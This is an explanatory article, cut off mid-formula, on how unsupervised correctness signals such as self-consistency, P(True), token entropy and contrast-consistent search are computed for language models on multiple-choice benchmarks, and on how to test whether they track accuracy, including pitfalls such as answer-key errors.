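# How well unsupervised correctness signals track language model accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks, and how to measure it

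## What an unsupervised correctness signal is and why anyone measures it

People usually measure how often a language model is right by giving it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions (items) with an answer key that lists the answers its makers count as correct. In a multiple-choice benchmark, each item has a few lettered options, and the key picks out one of them. Most questions people ask a model have no key. An unsupervised correctness signal is a number computed from the model's outputs or its activations (the intermediate values inside the network) that should be higher when the answer is right than when it is wrong. "Unsupervised" means that the calculation doesn't use a key, so the signal can be computed for these questions too.

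### One item, without the key

Suppose a model is asked which planet has the shortest day, (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Jupiter or (D) Saturn, and it answers D. An experimenter who knows no astronomy can still measure several things about that answer (the figures here are invented). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text, so she can read off the probability of each letter, perhaps 0.62 for D and 0.30 for C. She can ask the question fifty times with some randomness in the sampling. If D comes back 41 times, the model's self-consistency on this item, the share of samples that give its most common answer, is 0.82. She can ask the model how confident it is as a percentage and get a stated confidence of 85%. She can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability of "True", which researchers write as P(True). She can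 reword the question and measure how often the answer stays the same, which is perturbation consistency. If she has access to the network itself, she can also look at its activations. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) groups methods for estimating a model's uncertainty in roughly this way, into those that use token probabilities, repeated samples and internal signals.

None of this shows whether D is right. D is wrong, because Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours and Saturn takes over half an hour longer. A model may give the same answer 41 times because it has learned the fact or because it makes the same mistake in every sample, and the counts are the same in both cases. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists some causes of such repeated mistakes: a shared bias, a memorised rule of thumb, and a preference for one option position. Ding tested OpenAI's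 GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When the model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### Borrowing a key to test the signal

So a signal needs testing. The experimenter first computes it for every item in a benchmark without using the answer key. She then marks the model's answers against the key and checks whether the items with high signals are the ones the model got right. In Ding's study, 53 participants drew fifty samples per item, which is all that self-consistency requires. The study used the key only afterwards, to give each item its majority-correctness, which is 1 if the model's most common answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Work on training without labels follows the same rule. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) uses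 the key only to score the results of the label-free methods.

Researchers measure the signal on questions with known answers, where nobody needs it, because they hope its relation to accuracy also holds where the answers are unknown. If high self-consistency goes with right answers on several thousand items that people can mark, perhaps it also does on items that nobody can mark.

That last step is an inference that goes beyond any benchmark result. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that they score their methods against labels that would not exist for real tasks beyond human ability. They also argue that the usual test sets are too easy, because truth tends to be the most prominent thing that varies, right and wrong examples come in equal numbers, and every question has a definite answer.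 When they built datasets that lacked each of these features in turn, no technique they tried performed reliably.

A further problem is that an answer key records what informed people believe, and better datasets would not obviously fix this. On ordinary benchmark items, the true answer is almost always the one an expert would give, so a signal that follows expert opinion would score almost perfectly. It would then be wrong on the questions that experts get wrong, and no one would be able to notice.

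Still, a method that never used human labels has no obvious reason to fail where those labels run out, and there is a little evidence that it needn't. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tests one such method on deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task that has an answer key but that people do badly. Human annotators reached 60% accuracy. A model trained on its own mutually coherent labels reached 80%, the same as a model trained on the true labels. The method did no better than guessing when the "right" answer depended on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. It seems to bring out only distinctions the model already makes, and on questions nobody can mark, it is hard to tell whether the model makes the relevant one.

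*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) recommends checking the signal on a small labelled sample before trusting it in a new domain. This is sound advice when labels are expensive, but it doesn't help when nobody can produce them.

### Confidence, calibration, discrimination and difficulty

Discussions of these signals often run together four different things.

Confidence belongs to one model and one answer. The 85% that the model stated for Saturn is a confidence, whatever the truth about Saturn.

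A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence *p* are right a fraction *p* of the time, so calibration can only be judged over a set of answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. These averages combine errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic questions from the American law-school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. The models also guessed a person's age at death and stated how likely the guess was to fall within a given margin. At the tightest margin, one year, they claimed a 34.2% chance of success, while the chance calculated from life tables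 was 9.6%.

Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its scale. The usual summary is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher signal than a random wrong one, where 0.5 means no discrimination. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, or vice versa. A model that is right on 79% of items and always states 79% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the errors. Halving every confidence that a well-calibrated model states would ruin its calibration without changing the ranking.

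Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that putting more worked examples in the prompt mainly improved the calibration of the models' judgements of their own answers, and improved AUROC much less. Discrimination, which AUROC measures, is usually the first thing to check when testing whether a signal tracks accuracy, because rescaling with some labelled data can correct poor calibration but can't add information to a ranking that has none.

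Difficulty is a property of the item, relative to a population of answerers. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measure population difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that get the item wrong. One of their examples is a competition maths problem that three quarters of the reference models failed. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got it right. When the researchers gave it the problem in seven other forms with the same meaning, it chose the right option twice, chose a wrong option three times and gave no readable answer twice. Its perturbation consistency was low, as expected for a hard item, even though its original answer was correct.

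Bao and colleagues found that, even among problems a model had answered correctly, inconsistency under rewording correlated with population difficulty, at 0.42 on one set of maths problems and 0.55 on another. This complicates measuring correctness, because hard items are also the ones that any given model tends to miss. A signal that tracks only difficulty will therefore correlate with correctness, even if it holds no further information about whether a particular model got a particular item right. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern in a footnote and partly tested it. They took two models of about equal ability with different training data, trained them to predict success on a question, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The predictions therefore captured something beyond general difficulty, though the effect was modest.

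### Across items, across groups, across models

"The signal correlates with accuracy" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often gets quoted in support of another.

Tracking accuracy may mean that, for one model, the items with higher signals are more often right. Zhang and colleagues tested this on finance questions with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, varying each question in up to ten ways. Across the two models combined, answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 were wrong about 6% of the time, and the rest about 34% of the time. Even so, the high-consistency group held 60% of the errors, because it contained nine tenths of all the answers.

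Tracking accuracy may also mean that groups of items with a higher average signal have higher accuracy. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) tried to rank cities and product categories by how well a text classifier would do on each, using a second model's predictions of where the classifier would fail. The rankings were more reliable when the true accuracies were further apart. A signal can track accuracy across groups without tracking it within any of them. For example, a model could score 90% in history with a signal of 0.9 on every history item, and 60% in law with a signal of 0.6 on every law item. The signal would match accuracy perfectly across subjects but couldn't be used to tell which answers are wrong within either one.

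Tracking accuracy may also mean that models with a higher average signal are more accurate. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models six four-option benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. Consistency across wordings correlated with accuracy at −0.51 among models of up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network) and at +0.79 among larger models. Part of the reason for the negative correlation may be that the weakest models chose the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent. The six weakest all averaged 24% and had almost identical scores on every benchmark, as they would if they all answered this way.

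Relations of this last kind may help rank models, but even a strong one doesn't show which individual answers to distrust. In *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025) had models judge contests between other models. How consistently a model picked winners correlated at 91% with that model's own Elo score, a rating based on human verdicts in head-to-head contests.

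Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, show that two of these relations can differ within one study. They ran twelve models on four sets of multi-step questions. Self-consistency predicted correctness question by question on all four sets. Averaged per model, it correlated with accuracy at 0.93 and 0.87 on two sets but at only 0.43 and 0.46 on the others. They attribute the weaker correlations to confidently wrong models, which vary their answers as little as confidently right ones. That's plausible, but with twelve models a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with anything from no relation to a strong one.

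*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that self-consistency tracks accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset. Pooled results like this need particular care because they can reflect differences between items, datasets and models all at once, and the pooled curve doesn't show how much each contributes.

### A short history

The ideas took their present shape in 2022, on models far weaker than today's, so the scores below are of historical interest only.

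Self-consistency began as a way to raise accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled forty chains of reasoning per question and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. Much of the later literature builds on another of their observations, that the share of samples agreeing with the chosen answer correlated highly with accuracy and could therefore serve as an estimate of uncertainty.

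A few months later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether models could judge their own answers. Their largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities for lettered options when the prompt listed those options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both calibration and accuracy. P(True) comes from their later experiments on open questions, in which the model first proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true.

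*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, the first prominent attempt to find truth in a model's activations without labels. The method writes out a yes-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's activations for both versions instead of using its outputs. Then it searches for a direction in the activations along which the two versions get confident and opposite verdicts. The reasoning is that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other features in a network follow such a rule. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for reading answers off the model's outputs and 83.7% for a classifier trained with labels. Later researchers showed that the search can find prominent features other than truth.

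### What people want the signals for

The most immediate use is deciding when to trust an answer. Ding notes that working systems already use self-consistency to decide whether to pass a question to a different model, whether to decline to answer, and how many samples to draw. Each decision concerns a single answer, so the signal must track correctness across items for the model in question.

Unsupervised correctness signals are also used to train models. Several current methods reward a model, without using an answer key, for agreeing with its own majority answer or for spreading its answers less widely. Wen and colleagues trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it matched a counterpart trained on production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. A faulty signal can do more harm in training than in deciding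 whether to trust an answer, because training on it can reinforce the mistakes the model makes most consistently.

Safety researchers are most interested in using these signals to judge models on tasks that humans can't check. When no expert can mark a model's answer, an unsupervised signal may be one of the few pieces of evidence available. Using it means assuming that a signal that works on answers experts can mark also works on answers they can't. If that assumption is wrong, the signal could keep failing without anyone finding out.

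## Computing the signals

Suppose a benchmark item asks which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars, with the options (A) carbon dioxide, (B) nitrogen, (C) oxygen and (D) argon. An experimenter can compute every signal for this one item without using the fact that A is correct. The model's figures below are invented.

### Option probability, margin and entropy

The cheapest signals come from a single call. The experimenter gives the model the question and options in a prompt that ends where the answer letter should come, and reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. The model also puts some probability on tokens that aren't options, such as "The" or a line break. Say the four letters get 0.63, 0.135, 0.09 and 0.045, which add up to 0.90. Michael and colleagues divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters:

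P(A) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)]

Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four gives 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) skips the division and uses the raw probability, here 0.63, which mixes doubt about the answer with doubt about the format. The total is worth recording in either case. If it were only 0.2, the model would probably have produced something other than a letter, and the rescaled probabilities would describe an answer it was unlikely to give.

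Three numbers summarise the rescaled probabilities. The top option has probability 0.70. The margin, which is the top probability minus the next highest, is 0.55. The entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, is

H = −Σ p ln p = 0.25 + 0.28 + 0.23 + 0.15 ≈ 0.91 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Entropy runs from 0, when one option has all the probability, to ln 4 ≈ 1.39, when all four are equal. High entropy means doubt, so the experimenter has to flip its sign to get a signal that rises with correctness. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) uses entropy and top probability together on multiple-choice questions, and notes that with ten options the maximum is about 2.30. To compare items with different numbers of options, one can divide by the maximum, which gives 0.66 for the Mars item.

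Top probability, margin and entropy can disagree about which item a model is surer of. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0 to the options of one item, and 0.50, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16 to those of another. The top probability is the same for both. The second item has a larger margin (0.33 against 0), which indicates more confidence, but also higher entropy (1.24 against 0.69 nats), which indicates less.

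The main obstacle is limited access to token probabilities. Michael and colleagues could get only the five most likely tokens from GPT-4o, no token probabilities from OpenAI's o3 and nothing usable from DeepSeek. When an option was missing from the top five, they gave it a probability of zero, which can distort the entropy. If D were missing from the top five for the Mars item, for example, the entropy would fall from 0.91 to 0.75.

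### Asking the model about its answer

Computing P(True) takes two calls to the model, one to get an answer and one to have the model judge whether that answer is true or false. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) ask for "yes" or "no" instead and divide the probability of "yes" by the sum of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the model judges the answer "carbon dioxide" and gives 0.72 to "True" and 0.18 to "False", the same division gives 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80.

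On multiple-choice questions, the experimenter can also ask the model about each option in turn. The four probabilities needn't add up to 1, because the model evaluates each option separately. It might give 0.80 to carbon dioxide and 0.45 to nitrogen. Cao and colleagues instead show the model all the candidates at once. They sample several answers to an open question, merge those with the same meaning, list the results as lettered options along with "None of the above", and read the probability of each letter. With a single candidate, their method reduces to P(True).

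Stated confidence can be computed from the model's text alone. Michael and colleagues asked models for an answer letter and, in the same response, a probability for every option. They rescaled the probabilities when they didn't add up to 1. For example, if a model states 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05 for options A to D, which add up to 1.05, its confidence in A becomes 0.76. They dropped the few responses that gave zero to every option. The models often rounded to multiples of 5%, so many items have the same stated confidence. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities fell on such multiples.

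Bao and colleagues instead ask the model for its chance of answering the problem correctly, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as one of five labels from "very sure" to "very unsure". The model can reply without having chosen an answer, so its reply is closer to a forecast than to a judgement of a particular answer, such as carbon dioxide.

### Repeating the question

To measure self-consistency, the experimenter sends the same prompt *k* times. If ten samples of the Mars item give A seven times, B twice and C once, self-consistency is 7/10, or 0.70.

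With four options, self-consistency can't fall below 0.25, because four shares that add up to 1 can't all be smaller than that. With ten samples, some letter must come up at least three times, so the minimum rises to 0.30, and with five samples it is 0.40. A self-consistency of 0.40 from five samples is therefore the worst possible score, even though it is above the guessing rate of 0.25. These minimums assume that the experimenter leaves out responses with no readable letter. If those responses stay in the denominator, the value can drop below 0.25, and it then partly measures formatting failures.

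The same ten samples form 45 pairs. Both answers are A in 21 of them and B in one, so the pairwise agreement is 22/45, or about 0.49. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* links the two numbers by defining the self-consistency of a particular answer as the chance that an independent sample matches it. Six of the other nine samples match any given A, one of nine matches a given B, and none matches the C. Averaging these fractions over all ten samples gives 22/45 again. Since 0.70 and 0.49 describe the same behaviour, a study that reports "agreement" has to specify which measure it uses.

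Under this definition, the probability that a second sample agrees with the first equals the self-consistency of the first answer. One pair of samples gives little information about a single item, but with one pair per item, the fraction of pairs that agree over several hundred items is a good estimate of the model's self-consistency.

Semantic entropy also starts from repeated samples. It suits open questions, where the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Bao and colleagues take seven samples, add each to the first group whose answer is identical or that a model judges equivalent, and compute the entropy of the group sizes. On multiple-choice questions, each letter is already its own group, so semantic entropy is the entropy of the sampled letters. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two measures as functionally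 equivalent when answers are discrete. Adding semantic entropy to a multiple-choice study that already has self-consistency only applies another formula to the same counts.

For the Mars item, shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.80 nats, against 0.91 from the option probabilities. Part of that gap is an artefact of the small sample. Rare options like D often don't come up, which lowers the computed entropy by roughly (number of options − 1)/(2*k*), or 0.15 nats here.

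### Rewording the question

Perturbation consistency replaces identical prompts with different versions of the same problem. Bao and colleagues use seven versions and define it as

PC = (number of pairs of versions with the same readable answer) / (number of pairs),

with 21 pairs in the denominator. A missing answer never matches anything, including another missing answer, so a model that keeps failing to finish doesn't score as consistent. If the model answers A to five versions of the Mars question, B to one, and gives nothing readable for the last, ten pairs match and PC is 10/21, or 0.48. Qwen3-8B's seven answers to the competition problem described earlier score 4/21, or 0.19.

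For one of their maths sets, the seven versions were a paraphrase, a reordering of the premises, a rewrite in equivalent notation, an outline, a dialogue, a table of the options and a Chinese translation. A language model wrote each version, and another model call checked that the problem hadn't changed. All seven kept the options in their original order, so the result doesn't show whether the model favours a position. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token, so any variation in its answers comes from the wording. At higher temperatures, PC reflects both wording and sampling noise.

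### Confidence averaged over the whole response

Self-certainty uses every token the model writes. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure at each position how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution, and average over the *n* positions of the response:

self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σ ln(V × p),

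where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and the sum runs over all positions and all tokens. The value is 0 if every token is always equally likely, and it has no upper limit.

With four options standing in for the vocabulary (*V* = 4) and a single position, the Mars probabilities give a self-certainty of 0.50. Moving nearly all of D's probability to A changes the probabilities to 0.749, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.001. Entropy falls from 0.91 to 0.74, but self-certainty nearly triples, to 1.46. Self-certainty depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely tokens are, and almost all tokens in a real vocabulary are unlikely. Kang and colleagues chose it over entropy and several alternatives because it separated right from wrong responses better in their tests.

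*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several measures related to self-certainty that people use as training rewards, including average token entropy, the probability of the whole response, and the gap between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer. Self-certainty cannot be calculated exactly when a provider returns only the top tokens, and *TERMINATOR* (2026) uses a version based on the top twenty.

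In a 300-token response that ends in a letter, the letter supplies only one of the 300 values in an average over tokens. The rest come from the reasoning and the formatting, so average token entropy is a different quantity from the entropy over the answer options. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that, in the reasoning it examined, much of what filtering by token confidence detects is the length of the reasoning. Anyone using these averages should also record the token count, which takes no extra computation, and check whether it tracks accuracy as well on its own.

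### Reading activations

Unlike the other signals, a signal from activations requires the experimenter to fit it to many items before she can compute it for one. Contrast-consistent search fits a direction to pairs of "Yes" and "No" activations. To get these pairs, she turns each option into its own yes-or-no question ("Is it carbon dioxide?"), so the Mars item supplies four pairs.

The method doesn't determine which end of the fitted direction means "true", and its result depends on which of the network's layers the activations come from. When Wen and colleagues ran it for comparison, they used the answer key to choose the better end and the best layer, then reported that result. This is generous to a competing method, but a signal chosen this way is no longer fully unsupervised.

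Other probes learn to predict one of the sampling signals. Cao and colleagues train theirs on the confidence scores from their lettered lists. *Binary Agreement* fits a logistic regression to predict from the last token's activations whether a second sample agreed with the first. The chance of agreement is the self-consistency, so the regression learns to predict self-consistency. Once fitted, it needs only one response per new question, but it shares self-consistency's flaws as a guide to truth.

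The signals differ greatly in what they cost and what access they require:

| Signal | Mars item | Work per item | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability, margin, entropy | 0.70, 0.55, 0.91 nats | One call, one token | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | 0.80 | The answer, then a one-token call | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | 0.76 | Nothing extra, or a second response if asked separately | Text |
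| Self-consistency, pairwise agreement, semantic entropy | 0.70, 0.49, 0.80 nats | Ten responses | Text |
| Perturbation consistency | 0.48 | Seven responses, plus at least 14 calls to write and check the versions, which other models can reuse | Text |
| Self-certainty | 0.50 nats, on the options alone | Nothing beyond the response | All next-token probabilities |
| Contrast-consistent search | Needs many items | Eight passes through the network, plus the fitting | Activations |

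### Mutual predictability: scoring a whole labelling

Mutual predictability is a different kind of signal, because it rates a whole set of labels at once. Wen and colleagues use it in internal coherence maximization, their method for labelling a dataset without a key. In their format, the Mars item becomes four claims, one per option, and each claim gets the label True or False. For each claim in the set, the model sees all the other claims with their labels and predicts the label of this one. The score is the sum of the log probabilities:

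P(D) = Σ ln P(label of claim i | claim i, all the other labelled claims).

The score is high when the labels follow a pattern that lets the model predict each one from the rest. If the model, given the other labels, assigns probability 0.9 to True for the carbon dioxide claim, labelling that claim True adds ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the score, and labelling it False adds ln 0.1 = −2.30. The same claim with the same label would add a different amount if the other labelled claims changed, so a single term isn't a confidence in the usual sense. Unlike contrast-consistent search, the method has a way to tell which side is true. The model has learned how the words "True" and "False" are normally used, so reversing every label will generally lower the score.

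Labels can also be predictable for a bad reason, such as every claim having the same one. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for contradictions:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

Here I(D) counts contradictions among the labels, and α, usually 50, sets the balance. For question answering, the method's rule is that two different answers can't both be true. On a four-option item, it still allows all four claims to be False, so someone applying the method to a benchmark could reasonably require exactly one True per item.

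Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. Pick eight examples, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that have a logical connection to labelled ones get extra weight, for instance a factor of 100.
3. Give it the label the model finds likeliest in view of all the current labels.
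4. Repair contradictions. For each contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and take the one with the highest U, if it improves on the current score.
5. Compare the new U with the old one. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−d/T), and otherwise undo it.
6. Lower T and return to step 2.

T is a "temperature" borrowed from simulated annealing, a standard search technique, and is unrelated to the model's sampling temperature. It starts at 10 and falls as 10/(1 + 0.99 ln n), where *n* is the iteration number. The search accepts a change that lowers U by 5 with 61% probability at the first iteration and about 2% at the thousandth. Accepting such changes early helps the search escape from a poor random start. Similarly, repairing contradictions before comparing scores helps because a correct new label may contradict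 several wrong old ones, and the algorithm can fix those before deciding whether to reject the new label.

Wen and colleagues needed between 2.0 and 3.9 iterations per label when labelling 128 examples. The number of predictions is much higher, because computing U for 128 labels takes 128 predictions, each with the other 127 examples in the prompt. Rescoring the growing set at every iteration would take roughly 16,000 to 32,000 predictions in total. For larger datasets, they use a variant that splits the data into parts, trains a copy of the model on all parts but one, relabels the part left out, and repeats. When labels in a related group conflict, the variant keeps the most confident label and changes the others to be consistent with it.

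### Choices that change the number

Two experimenters can compute "the same" signal for the same model and item and get quite different values.

Sampling temperature is the most obvious reason. When the model answers directly with a letter, a temperature of *T* raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. The Mars item's 0.70 becomes 0.84 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.93 at 0.5, and at 0 the model always answers A. Self-consistency changes too, so values from different temperatures aren't comparable. When the model reasons first, the temperature affects every token and no simple formula applies. *Binary Agreement* tried 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on reasoning models and found no significant difference in its calibration results. Some hosted models have a fixed temperature. Michael and colleagues found that o3 runs only at 1.

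More samples give a more precise estimate. If the true share of A is 0.70, the standard error is 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with fifty. Arana and colleagues used five samples, so with four options self-consistency can only be 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. They argue that separating full agreement from any disagreement captures most of the information. This is less convincing for a strong model that is nearly always consistent. On an item with a true share of 0.90, the model gives five identical answers 59% of the time, and the item then looks the same as one with a share of 0.99.

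Prompt wording affects every signal. The effect is clearest for stated confidence, because the prompt defines what the number means. *Binary Agreement* tried ten prompts for its stated-confidence baseline and kept the one with the best results, which is another indirect use of the answer key. To keep a signal strictly unsupervised, an experimenter has to fix the wording beforehand, or choose it on separate items and say so.

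The experimenter must also decide whether to use the option's letter or its written answer. Letters are single tokens, so their probabilities are easy to compare, but they also reflect any preference the model has for a particular letter. The probability of a written answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. If every token has probability 0.9, a one-token answer scores 0.90 and a two-token answer 0.81. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes this penalty. If the model splits its probability between "carbon dioxide" and "CO2", the experimenter still has to add the two probabilities together. She also needs a rule for sampled responses that pair a letter with the text of a different option.

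For current models, the most important choice is whether to measure before or after the model reasons. Once the reasoning contains "so the answer must be A", the next letter is almost certain to be A, so its probability mostly reflects agreement with what the model has just written. Michael and colleagues identified this problem in their planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence. *Think or Not?* (2025) found that in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, entropy over the possible answers fell step by step during reasoning that led to correct answers.

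That alone could just mean that reasoning works. But Welch and colleagues found that confidence also rises for wrong answers in models that take images as well as text. They took responses to open questions about images, hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking of right and wrong answers and 1 is a perfect one, the signal rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it had without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21, so a good part of the drop in the signal comes from the answer appearing in the reasoning. The experiment needs to be repeated on text-only models, but the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on images.

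Measuring before the reasoning avoids this, but the model may favour one option beforehand and another afterwards, and the signal then describes an answer it didn't give. Sampling several responses avoids both problems. In the Mars item, each of the ten responses might end with a probability of 0.99 on its own letter, including the two that chose B and the one that chose C. Averaging the final probabilities over all ten gives roughly 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, which are the vote shares that self-consistency computes. After the model reasons, its uncertainty still shows up in the differences between responses, but it can't be read from any one of them.

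## Marking the answers and measuring the relation

Marking a strong model's answers against the key is often the weakest step in testing a signal, even though with lettered options it only means comparing two letters. The model makes so few mistakes that there can be about as many faulty marks as real mistakes.

### Which answer to mark

Suppose the fifty samples on the planet question from the first section were 41 for Saturn and 9 for Jupiter, the correct answer. Majority-correctness is then 0, sample accuracy (the share of samples that are right) is 0.18, and a single sample would be right 18% of the time. Majority-correctness, sample accuracy or the correctness of a single sample can serve as the outcome, and the choice can change the results for the same signal.

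A sensible rule is to mark the answer that the signal describes. Option probability, P(True) and stated confidence usually describe one response, so that is the response to mark. Self-consistency describes the most common answer. Ding's main outcome is whether the majority answer is correct, because voting systems return that answer.

Another reason to avoid sample accuracy here is that it equals self-consistency by definition when the majority answer is right. If a model's majority answer were right 80% of the time whether its self-consistency was 0.9 or 0.5, self-consistency would be useless for finding its errors. Yet its average sample accuracy would be at least 0.72 on items with self-consistency 0.9 and at most 0.50 on items with self-consistency 0.5. For a model that is wrong on most items, higher self-consistency can instead lower sample accuracy, because repeating a wrong answer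 leaves fewer samples for the right one. That may be why Ding's smallest model, right on 40% of GPQA entries, showed a correlation of 0.21 with majority-correctness but only 0.12 with sample accuracy.

If ten samples split 4–4–2, two answers tie for most common, and the experimenter needs a rule for choosing which one to mark, such as taking whichever came up first. She should set this rule before looking at the answer key.

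### Responses with no readable answer

Counting unreadable responses as wrong can understate a model's accuracy. *The Metanym Game* (2026) reports a run of GPQA Diamond that limited responses to 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the limit so often that 103 of its 198 responses had no readable answer. Counting those as wrong gave it an accuracy of 41% (82 of 198), although it was right on 82 of the 95 responses that contained an answer. The experimenters raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and reran only the unreadable cases, after which 13 were still unreadable.

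The script that looks for the answer letter can also lower measured accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found that five small models scored between 71% and 90% on a set of science questions, but between 10% and 20% when the prompt asked for reasoning first. The script expected the letter at the very start of the response or of its last line. Changing only the script recovered most of the lost accuracy.

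Counting unreadable responses as wrong can inflate the measured relation if the same responses also lower the signal, as they do in perturbation consistency. Dropping them can also bias the result, since responses that run out of tokens probably come from harder items. It's best to fix the cause, rerun only the unreadable cases, and report results with and without any that are still unreadable.

Signals can be unreadable too. Ding could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of 50 GPQA items, and those 39 were a favourable subset, so the figures aren't comparable with those for self-consistency on all 50. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that one prompt wording got almost no readable confidences from Mistral-7B on three of five datasets, while other wordings mostly worked, a difference that averaging over wordings would have hidden.

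### Errors in the key

Item 428 of MMLU, a widely used benchmark covering 57 subjects, asks which biotic (living) factor could affect the growth of an animal population. The answer key lists the destruction of the ozone layer as correct, but *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the right option is a sudden reduction in the animals' food.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators checked 5,700 questions by hand, looking up each question's original source where they could find it. The paper estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, 57% of the analysed questions did. Not all of these errors are wrong answer keys. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates wrong keys from ambiguous questions, which have more than one valid answer, and from faults in the automatic grading.

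Estimates for GPQA are less certain because so few people can check the questions. In a post on an NYU site, one of its authors puts expert agreement at 74% for all the questions collected, after allowing for mistakes that the experts admitted. The Diamond set keeps only questions that both checking experts got right, or that one got right and the other missed through a clear mistake. The author therefore estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, and guesses that the share is near the top of that range. According to LabIndex, the research group Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of Diamond questions may be invalid.

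The highest GPQA Diamond score listed by Artificial Analysis is 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. If 8% of the questions (about 16) are invalid, the model must have matched the answer key on at least nine of them. This is possible because a flawed question can still have an obvious intended answer, and the NYU post describes experts agreeing on one such question. Anyone testing a signal on this model would therefore be trying to predict which seven or so answers are marked wrong, when an unknown number of those marks are due to errors in the benchmark.

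Wrong answer keys matter more when the model is more accurate. If a model truly gets 950 of 1,000 items right and 3% of the keys are wrong at random, about 28.5 of its right answers will be marked wrong. Nearly all of its 50 real errors will still be marked wrong too, since a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong key. That gives about 78.5 apparent errors, 36% of which are right answers.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive what such errors do to AUROC. If the errors are unrelated to the signal once true correctness is fixed, their formula simplifies to

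measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1),

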